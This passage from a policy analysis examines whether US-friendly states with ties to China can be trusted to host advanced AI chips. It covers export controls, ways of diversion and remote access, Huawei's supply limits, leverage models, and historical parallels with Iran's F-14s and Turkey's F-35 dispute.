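# Whether Allied States with Close Ties to a Rival Can Be Trusted to Host AI Computing Power

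## What hosting AI chips involves and how it can go wrong

Companies train and run modern AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The processing power of these chips is usually called compute. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced ones, and the United States government uses export law to decide which foreign buyers may have them. A growing number go to countries that are friendly to the United States but also trade, invest or cooperate militarily with China or Russia. A host is a state where advanced AI chips run, and the supplier is the state that controls their export. Many hosts are middle powers, states with real economic or regional weight that are not among the leading AI powers. Many also hedge, which means they keep useful ties with two rival powers so as not to depend on either.

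In November 2025 the United States approved exports of advanced chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. The terms reportedly included Saudi investment in the United States and safeguards to keep Chinese organisations away from the chips, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both American and Chinese data centre operators in only five states, including Saudi Arabia. The United States therefore has to judge whether it can rely on the Saudi government's promise to protect the chips, and what it can do if the promise fails.

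### What is in the building, and who controls it

The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings hold tall cabinets of servers, called racks, and the cables that let thousands of chips work on a single model. Cooling and electrical equipment take up much of the remaining space. One rack of Nvidia's training chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, Quartz (2026) reported. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. One gigawatt would power about 7,000 to 8,000 such racks if none of it went to cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of a comparable American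 site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, at $32 billion, and says it has enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Nobody can hide or move a site this large, but a single server removed from it would fit in a van.

An AI data centre involves four parties, each of which may have a different nationality: the host state; the owner of the building and chips (sometimes two separate owners); the operator, which runs the machines and decides who gets an account; and the customer, whose programs run on them. Microsoft, for example, has licences to ship Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100 model to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It uses its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and works with G42, an Emirati AI company, to serve organisations across the country. In this case the host state is the UAE, the operator is American, and the customer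 may be an Abu Dhabi ministry or a firm from another country.

Nationality matters because it gives governments competing legal claims. International law gives a state authority over what happens on its soil, under the territorial principle, and over its own citizens and companies abroad, under the nationality principle. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the two principles give authority to different governments. In 2024 they searched 193 countries for data centre projects outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked the underlying news reports and announcements by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it runs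 the facility or sells cloud services from it. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value, and for 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies outside China accounted for about 1% of the value, and confirmed domestic operators for only 11%. A government that builds data centres at home for independence may therefore find that an American company runs the largest of them. The researchers estimate that Washington has some legal hold over roughly 76% of world compute, including the 54% located in the United States.

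These figures are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. Their search question also included the phrase "sovereign compute projects", which favours the kind of project that governments like to announce. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals. Still, the gap between 18% and 48% is wide enough to indicate that American operators run the big sites, even if the figures are well off. That may not give Washington much control, since a legal claim on an operator is of little use if the operator or the host will not cooperate.

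### American export law in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. For many controlled goods an exporter needs a licence, which is government permission for a particular shipment and can carry conditions. Licence exceptions allow whole classes of shipment without a licence, and how many apply depends on the destination's country group. Country Group A:5 gets the most favourable treatment, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. The D groups cover countries that raise particular concerns, such as missile technology (D:4) or being under an American arms embargo (D:5, which includes China). The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5 with special limits on chips.

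While country groups classify places, the Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government judges are acting, or might act, against its security or foreign policy. Nobody may send these organisations controlled goods without a licence, but a listed company can get around the restrictions by working through an unlisted one. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change until January 2027 as part of a trade deal with China.

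The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and made two other changes that matter more for hosts. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries beyond China, including those in group D:4, which contains the UAE. It also applied the requirement to companies based on their ownership, so a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever it is located. Wise reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. These rules governed shipments of chips, so they did not cover a Chinese company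 that rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. BIS did not write a licence requirement for that case until November 2026.

### Five ways hosting can fail

The oldest worry is diversion, the movement of chips from the approved buyer or place to a forbidden one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. American prosecutors had broken it up by December 2025. Diversion gives a rival's AI companies and armed forces compute that the supplier wanted to deny them, and the harm depends on what the rival can buy openly. Since January 2026 BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case, and by May it had reportedly approved ten Chinese firms as buyers. A smuggled H200 therefore does less harm to the United States than it did before,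 while a smuggled chip from the newer Blackwell generation, which Washington had not cleared for China, does more. The people best placed to stop diversion are those who handle the chips: exporters and resellers who check their buyers, customs officers in the host country, and the data centre's owner, who can count its servers. But resellers can also take part in diversion. The Congressional Research Service notes that employees of the server makers Supermicro and Lenovo reportedly helped Chinese firms obtain controlled chips, so chips may be diverted through a host country that has done nothing wrong.

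Remote access lets a customer in another country use AI chips over a network without moving them, so an inspector who counts the servers will find every one in place. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it fears that a rival will train models that help it design weapons, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. An operator can cut off a remote customer within minutes, which is impossible with a smuggled chip, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Prevention falls mainly to the operator, because only the operator sees who logs in. The operator must also find out who owns the customer, and shell companies slow this down. Under the November 2026 rule, the duty continues after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains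 that a change of use can require a new licence even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

AI models hosted abroad can also be stolen. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A data centre has to hold a model's weights to run it, so a company that serves its best models from a foreign site presumably keeps copies of its most valuable property there. Gomes writes about models whose makers publish the weights on purpose, but much of the analysis also applies to stolen ones. The holder can run and alter the model without its maker's help, and can remove its safety training cheaply. In one experiment that Gomes cites, this took ten training examples and less than 20 cents. Nobody can recall a copy once it is taken. To reduce the risk, the developer can keep its strongest models at home, and the operator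 can encrypt weights and restrict access to the machines. The host's police can also help, although its intelligence service may be the one stealing the weights. American export law adds little protection, since BIS withdrew its control on model weights in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. Know-how is even harder to guard, because the host is often paying partly for local engineers to learn to build and run a large cluster, and those engineers may later work for anyone.

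The host may also use its chips or its control of the site against the supplier. It could run surveillance or weapons work that the supplier opposes on its own chips, perhaps together with the rival. It could also withdraw the site's building permit or grid connection, or threaten to do so during a dispute about something else. An American operator offers some protection against misuse of the chips because it can refuse a job, but much less against seizure because the local police answer to the host. The supplier can respond by withholding the next shipment of chips, spare parts and software updates. That deters a government that wants to keep doing business with the United States, but has little effect on one that has decided to accept the loss.

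A host that keeps all its promises can still lose the site to an enemy attack. Citing Reuters, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE is replacing its single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. An attack could destroy the investment and the compute that customers depend on, and the supplier may have to defend buildings in another country's war. Air defence is the responsibility of the host and its allies, while owners can spread the chips across several sites or put them behind concrete. Spreading them out makes the other risks harder to manage, because inspectors then have many sites to monitor instead of one.

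### Three questions inside the word "trust"

An official who calls a host trustworthy may mean that it intends to keep its promises, that it is able to keep them, or that it will still want to keep them in ten years. Each claim needs different evidence. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS explained why it gave the UAE its better status. Some of the reasons concern the UAE's intentions: decades of cooperation against Iran, help during a recent American military operation, and investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. Others concern its ability, such as its own system of trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there. The evidence of intention is weaker than it looks when applied to chips and China, because a state can sincerely oppose Iran and still see no reason to turn away Chinese business.

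A government may forbid the re-export of chips in good faith but lack the inspectors to enforce the ban, or a company register that shows who really owns a tenant. Washington can easily mistake such a government for one that deliberately ignores smuggling. The November 2026 rule includes a warning that countries which "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or a worse place in the export system. These penalties may push a government that ignores smuggling to act, but one that lacks inspectors needs training and staff, and punishing it may only make it less willing to report what it finds.

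An inspection today cannot settle what a host will want in ten years, because governments change, and so do their views of which great power is the safer friend. The supplier's leverage, its ability to change another state's conduct by offering or withholding something that state wants, may also shrink. Scholars of foreign investment call this the obsolescing bargain: an investor's bargaining power tends to fall once its costly assets, classically a mine, are on the host's soil. AI chips fit this pattern only partly, because they become outdated within a few years and the host must come back for new ones. Richardson and colleagues found that the chips were American-designed in every AI project where they could identify them, but they also warn that foreign buyers may eventually turn to substitutes. A host that can replace its chips from elsewhere has much less reason to keep a promise it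 regrets.

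## Why supply chips to a state that also deals with a rival: the arguments and the bargaining

How firmly a host keeps its promises depends partly on what other chips it could buy, and officials in Washington have disagreed about those alternatives since the first big Gulf deals of May 2025. Some believe that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will supply any country the United States turns away, while others believe it has very little to sell. If Huawei can supply these countries, refusing a hedging state mostly loses the United States a customer. If it can't, the United States can refuse without losing the sale to Huawei, or ask for good terms in return for its chips.

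### Sell freely, hold back or sell with conditions

People who want the United States to sell chips freely care most about market share. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips also adopts American software and cloud services, and its engineers learn to work with them, so it will probably buy its next generation of chips from Nvidia too. In May 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used a visit to Saudi Arabia to call for fewer restrictions on chips, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. Nvidia and Microsoft had already fought the limits that the Biden administration, in its last days, placed on exports to most countries. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called American export controls on China a failure in May 2025.

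Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) that the United States must add compute abroad to stay ahead of China, and that clear, repeatable export terms would lead emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. His longer paper, *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman 2026), says the Gulf states bring capital, spare electricity and fast construction. In the exchange, which Soliman calls "compute-for-alignment", the host ties its technology to the American system, and the United States takes on no new duty to defend the host. He also warns that the Gulf states could pursue their plans through Beijing, though that route would be longer and more complicated.

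Sceptics worry about control. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states will always hedge and will not walk away from China. He expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the region, but asked how much control the United States would have over machines thousands of miles away in the desert. He also feared that Gulf subsidies would draw the industry abroad, as foreign subsidies had done with flat screens and solar panels. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power will depend on how many chips it has to run them. On this view, a huge cluster in Abu Dhabi would make the UAE more powerful even if no Chinese customer used it.

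Few sceptics want to end exports. During Trump's Gulf visit, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are and make chipmakers report any that are diverted. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), the AI company Anthropic supported the Biden administration's export limits but proposed letting countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

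People who would sell on conditions hold a similar view. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* (2024) that Washington should supply the Gulf and use its lead in chips to obtain security commitments. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that some Trump administration officials similarly thought Nvidia's dominance gave Washington leverage to demand stronger security at foreign data centres. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticises the July 2026 change in the UAE's status, arguing that Washington gave up much of its control over compute and received no visible concession on China or Russia in return.

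Soliman also accepts security conditions, but he wants the Commerce Department to publish them so that companies can plan. The practical dispute is therefore about how much to ask for and how long to hold out for it, both of which depend on how good the alternative is.

### How many chips can China export?

Fears about Huawei's chip exports in 2025 went beyond the evidence of actual sales. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI programme that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day, Sacks cited reports of the speech to justify repealing the Biden limits. The minister's office then retracted the remarks, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* described Huawei's approaches to other buyers that year, none of which had yet produced a confirmed deal. The Mohamed bin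 Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi had shown no interest, and the offer to Malaysia involved only about 3,000 chips.

The offers are modest because Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, whose chips are also much more powerful. Measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, Huawei will make about 880,000 and Nvidia about 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the most favourable end of the estimates. A year earlier, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also put it at about 4% in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), even though he assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI now expects.

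The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese factories would soon be able to make enough of the processors themselves. That forecast is consistent with low total output, because a processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has used up much of its foreign stockpile, and has designed one version of its newest chip around a slower type of memory that is easier to get.

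Abu Dhabi plans five gigawatts of AI computing capacity. Soliman estimates that each gigawatt would take about 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On paper, one of the latest Blackwells does as much arithmetic as 6.75 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Replacing the Blackwells in one gigawatt would therefore take roughly 3.4 million Ascends, more than two years of Huawei's entire production at the 2026 rate.

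Huawei's customers at home also want those chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That site would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components are scarce.

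Huawei is a more serious competitor for small orders. A government that wants to run existing models for its own ministries may need only a few thousand chips, which Huawei could spare. The price may also be reasonable. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and a comparable Nvidia chip about $40,000. The Nvidia chip does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer about the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more for running a finished model.

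Huawei can also rent out compute instead of selling chips. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei designed the service to keep a training job running for 40 days, so it is aiming at model developers as well as users. The company has looked at Malaysia and Egypt as markets, and its cloud chief said in June that it might place Ascend chips in Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. Beijing supports this export campaign. China now has something to offer, but a rented cluster does not give a Gulf state the gigawatt campus it wants on its own soil.

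Officials who favour quick sales reply that Huawei could use small deals now to lock in customers, then ship them larger volumes once it can make more chips. The memory shortage should ease, as Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. In the meantime, lock-in mostly helps Nvidia, which has the larger market and more mature software. The United States can therefore spend some months negotiating conditions with a large host, but it has less time with a small one that could manage with a few thousand Ascends.

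### What selling chips to China does to the argument

American policy towards China has made it harder to justify strict limits on hosts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse any sale of Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to buyers in China. Exporters must show that the sale will not delay American orders, keep total shipments to China to no more than half of what they ship to American customers, and have an American laboratory test the chips. They must also list the remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out forbidden ones.

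Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) said the records carry the status "Approved, not shipped" and relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

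If all 879,000 approved chips were delivered, they would match the computing power of everything Huawei makes in 2026. This assumes that the AMD chips among them are roughly as strong as the H200s, each of which does about as much arithmetic as an H100. Full delivery would also weaken the case for selling freely to hosts as a way to keep Huawei out, because a Chinese company that fills its data centres with H200s leaves more Ascends for Huawei to export.

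The security case for restricting hosts' access to H200s is now weak. Nvidia has permission to sell 75,000 of them directly to Tencent, so it makes little sense to refuse 10,000 to a Malaysian data centre because Tencent might rent them. The Gulf states, however, are buying Blackwell chips, and the case for restricting those remains because Washington has not cleared them for China.

BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. Tencent can therefore have an application considered for a data centre in Shenzhen but should expect a refusal for one in Jakarta. This rule is an odd way to limit Chinese compute, because the company and the chips are the same in both cases, but it works better as protection for American cloud companies abroad. In late 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and he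 warned that H200 sales would let China build such clusters.

Beijing's import policy could push chips outside the mainland. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), when the Chinese authorities allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, they required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China. A site in Southeast Asia would face the presumption of refusal.

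In November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States. Officials in these countries can reasonably ask why their companies need permission to buy chips that Washington has agreed to sell to firms it links to the Chinese military. One answer is that Chinese buyers need a licence too. But the new rule is harder to present as a security measure because its preference for American ownership is hard to separate from commercial interest.

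### How supplying something creates power

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of bargain long before AI chips existed. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined the hold Germany had gained over south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. He argued that trade supplies a country with useful goods but also creates power, because either side can stop it. The side that would suffer more is in the weaker position, and how much it would suffer depends on what it gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find a replacement. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria made up a very small part of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria badly but barely affected Germany. Hirschman added that trade also creates groups in the weaker country, such as exporters, who press their government to stay on good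 terms with the stronger one.

The same reasoning applies to a host that gets all its advanced chips from American designers. The host would need years to replace those chips, while Nvidia could sell them to other buyers. A national AI company whose business depends on American chips may also argue at home for keeping the US government satisfied.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, Raymond Vernon used mines and oil fields to explain why the obsolescing bargain sets in. Before a company invests, the host government has an untested deposit and needs foreign money and skill, so it offers low taxes and a long contract. Once the mine is running, the company cannot take it away. The risk that justified the generous terms has passed, and local staff are learning how to run the site. The government then raises taxes, demands a share or takes over the whole business.

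Stephen Kobrin later tested the idea on factories in developing countries. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), he found that foreign companies lose bargaining power slowly, if at all, in industries where technology keeps changing. A company that always has newer technology to offer keeps that power. The AI chip industry is an extreme case.

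In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks rather than single investments. They observed that global systems for payments and data tend to develop a few hubs that most users depend on. A government with legal power over a hub can collect information about its users and shut some of them out. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to. The United States can deny users AI chips because the leading designers are American. It is less able to collect information about users unless the operator is also American, which is one reason Washington prefers American operators.

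Each time a government uses its control of a hub to cut a state off, other states have more reason to find another route, even a worse one, and the hub loses some of its value as a weapon. A host may keep a small Huawei contract solely to have such an alternative.

### What is different about chips

AI chips keep working after a host breaks with its supplier, but they fall behind quickly, whereas a copper mine can produce for decades without the company that opened it. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the previous generation. If a host with a fixed electricity supply could not buy Rubin, its Blackwells would therefore give it less than a fifth of the computing that a neighbour could get from Rubin with the same power. The host could still run a ministry's chatbot, but it could no longer compete to train leading models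 or sell compute at a good price.

Buildings, power plants and grid connections last for decades and cannot be moved, so bargaining power depends heavily on who paid for them. If an American company owns the campus, the host's government can threaten an expensive asset, much as Vernon described. If the host paid, the supplier has leverage, because the host needs new imported chips every few years to earn back the billions it spent. When a campus has Gulf owners and American operators, each side has some leverage over the other.

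The host can reduce its dependence by refitting the data halls for Huawei's systems. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while a single Nvidia rack connects 72. Huawei's approach takes more space and far more chips, which it has in short supply.

### Leverage before and after a delivery

The supplier's leverage can be written as a subtraction:

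leverage = value to the host of future American deliveries − value of the rival's best offer

Chips already delivered give the supplier no leverage unless it can switch them off remotely, because the host keeps them whether or not it breaks its promises. The host has a reason to keep a promise as long as the supplier's leverage is larger than what the host would gain by breaking it.

Suppose a host has agreed to buy three batches of American chips, each worth $10 billion more to it than the price it pays. The rival can offer only a fifth of that value. These numbers are invented for illustration.

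| Moment | Future American deliveries ($ billion) | Rival's best offer ($ billion) | Leverage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first delivery | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| After one batch | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| After all three, with no further order in view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some years later, when the host needs three new batches | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| The same moment, if the rival can offer four-fifths of the value | 30 | 24 | 6 |

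If a Chinese company offered the host benefits worth $10 billion for secret access to the chips, the host would refuse before the first delivery and after one batch. It would accept once all three batches had arrived, unless it was already thinking about replacements. A sensible government would be thinking about them, so the supplier's leverage over a real host should never fall quite to zero. The last row shows a more lasting danger for the supplier, in which the host still needs new chips but can get nearly as good a deal elsewhere.

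Delivering chips in small batches gives the recipient a reason to behave well, because most of the chips are still to come. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. By Soliman's figure, the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would need about 2.5 million, so G42's allotment was about 1.4% of the total, and the UAE still had the rest to gain. The July 2026 rule weakened this incentive by giving the UAE much freer access, although Washington could reverse the rule.

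### How long the partnership has to last

Leverage is of little use if the partnership breaks down through a coup, a war or a new government with different allies. Suppose the chance of such a break is 3% each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The probability that the partnership survives *n* years is then 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 89% over a four-year chip life and about 63% over 15 years.

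Both the 3% and the four years are assumptions, and nobody has good enough data to estimate the real rate for AI hosts. With a yearly risk of 1%, the failure rates would be about 4% and 14%, and with 6%, about 22% and 60%. Breaks also tend to cluster around a succession or a regional war, so a constant rate is a simplification.

Still, the comparison is useful for deciding what to send. A supplier that sells one generation of chips needs the host to stay friendly for about four years, and can reassess the host before selling the next. A company that pays for a power plant or a campus needs that friendship to last much longer. Know-how and stolen model weights also outlast any chip, so the supplier should judge those risks over the longer period.

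### When a threat to stop supply is weak

The subtraction above assumes that the supplier would stop deliveries after a breach. If the host doubts this, the supplier has less leverage. Before the first delivery, the host in the example stood to lose $24 billion. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that Washington will carry out the threat, its expected loss falls to $6 billion. It would then take the Chinese company's $10 billion, even though the rival's chips are no better than before.

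The main reason to doubt that a supplier would punish a security breach is that it wants other things from the host, such as the UAE's promised investments and its support against Iran. Lost chip sales matter less. McGuire noted in late 2025 that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand, so it could sell a withheld batch elsewhere. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved chips for the UAE only after pressing it to make good on its investment pledges. Washington thus used some of its leverage to obtain investment, which it then had a reason not to endanger by punishing a breach.

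Energy may constrain American companies less than it seemed to. Soliman sees spare Gulf electricity as the quickest way to turn chips into working compute. But in a model that Just Security describes, the UAE's advantage was small even before the war, when connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there and two years in the United States. The model then adds a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. These assumptions are fairly mild, but they push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. If the model is right, American companies would lose less by leaving than Emirati officials might hope.

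Military ties, however, weaken US leverage over the host. Soliman argued in February 2026 that Gulf data centres would create shared interests without obliging the United States to defend them. Early the next month, Iranian attacks disabled Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE. It is harder for the United States to threaten a host over who rents its chips when it needs that host's help in a war and American companies' buildings there are under fire.

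The United States can make its threats more believable by making them smaller. Few hosts would expect it to end a trillion-dollar relationship because one tenant turned out to have a Chinese parent company. Delaying the next batch of chips by three months, or demanding more frequent inspections, would harm the supplier much less and be easier to impose. Such penalties only work if officials find the breach and another batch still needs their approval.

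## Earlier cases of allies who held American weapons: Iran, Turkey and the UAE

The United States has sold its best fighter aircraft to friendly governments for decades, knowing a rival would gain if a buyer changed sides or let the rival near the aircraft. A revolution overthrew Iran's government after the aircraft had arrived. Turkey bought a Russian air defence system while it waited for its American jets. The UAE negotiated for the same jets while Chinese companies worked on its phone networks and at one of its ports. In each case, Washington's control depended heavily on how many aircraft it had already delivered.

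### Iran: 79 fighters and two listening posts

In 1974 the Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats and several hundred long-range Phoenix missiles. The F-14 was then entering service with the US Navy, and no other foreign country ever bought it. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that wants far fewer arms sales, notes that the United States hoped a well-armed Iran would stabilise the Middle East. Iran had received 79 of the aircraft by the revolution of February 1979.

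Washington stopped supplying Iran after militants took the staff of the US embassy hostage that November. It could not recall the F-14s or switch them off. It could only withhold spare parts, technicians, and radar and missile upgrades, and this worked slowly. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Iranian F-14s were shooting down Iraqi aircraft that month. Historians of the war credit an F-14 with destroying a MiG-23 in January 1987, almost eight years after the revolution.

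Iranian mechanics kept the F-14 fleet flying with parts they stripped from grounded aircraft, made themselves or bought from smugglers. Western wartime estimates often put the number of flyable F-14s at ten or fewer, yet Iran flew 25 over Tehran in February 1985. The Reagan administration also broke the American embargo in 1985 and 1986, secretly selling Iran about 2,000 anti-tank missiles and parts for air defence missiles in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Two decades later Iran was still trying to buy F-14 parts, so the Pentagon shredded many of the Navy's retired F-14s to keep their parts out of Iran's hands.

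The United States lost its listening posts in Iran much faster. American technicians at Behshahr and Kabkan, in the north, picked up radio signals from Soviet missile tests in Kazakhstan. The Carter administration was counting on this information to check that Moscow kept to SALT II, an arms control treaty then close to completion. Both posts closed within weeks of the revolution. The United States later replaced part of the coverage with stations in western China run by Chinese technicians. China had been an American rival and would become one again, but at the time it was a partner against the Soviet Union.

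If the host's government turned hostile, the American owner of a data centre could lose the site as quickly as the United States lost Kabkan, and that government would have working chips, just as Iran had working F-14s.

### Turkey: denied the jets, but not persuaded

Turkey ordered the F-35, an American stealth fighter, and also helped build it. It joined the development programme in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 jets, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). Turkish companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated 6 to 7% of the programme's industrial work. Turkey formally received its first jet in Texas in June 2018, but its aircraft stayed in the United States while its pilots trained.

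In 2017 Turkey ordered the S-400, a Russian system of radars and missiles for shooting down aircraft. American officials feared that an S-400 radar working near F-35 fighter jets would gather data on how to detect them, and that Russia would obtain the data. They warned Turkey that it would lose the jets. Turkey accepted the first S-400 parts in July 2019 anyway, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme within days. Congress then banned any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400, and in December 2020 the United States sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency.

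The United States had about as much leverage in 2019 as a supplier can have, because it still held every one of Turkey's jets. Its threat to keep them did not stop Turkey from buying from Russia, but holding on to the jets kept them away from the Russian radar.

The break hurt both sides. Turkey lost its planned fleet and, by the Pentagon's estimate, more than $9 billion in future work. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million to move production elsewhere. It kept buying Turkish parts because new suppliers took time to qualify, and it largely phased them out only by 2022. A supplier that relies on a partner's factories, or on its electricity and money, may need years to fully carry out a threat to cut that partner off.

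Turkey has not found a good substitute for the F-35. The United States approved 40 new F-16s and upgrades for 79 older ones in 2024, but Newdick reports that the deal is moving slowly. Turkey has also agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons and is developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which faces engine supply problems.

On 1 December 2026 Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s and would get F-35s (Holland and Pamuk 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). The State Department then told Newdick's outlet that the American position had not changed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to verify that the S-400s are gone before any sale, and nobody has announced who will take them. The Turkish defence minister reportedly wants to settle the matter before 2027. Even then, the law requires a certification to Congress and a waiting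 period. Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump's push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026) adds that Democratic control of Congress complicates the plan.

If Turkey does give up the S-400, seven years of withholding the jets may be part of the reason, since Turkey still wants them. But Holland and Pamuk attribute the recent improvement in relations largely to the personal rapport between Trump and President Erdogan, which a supplier can hardly plan for.

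### The UAE: a sale that stalled before delivery

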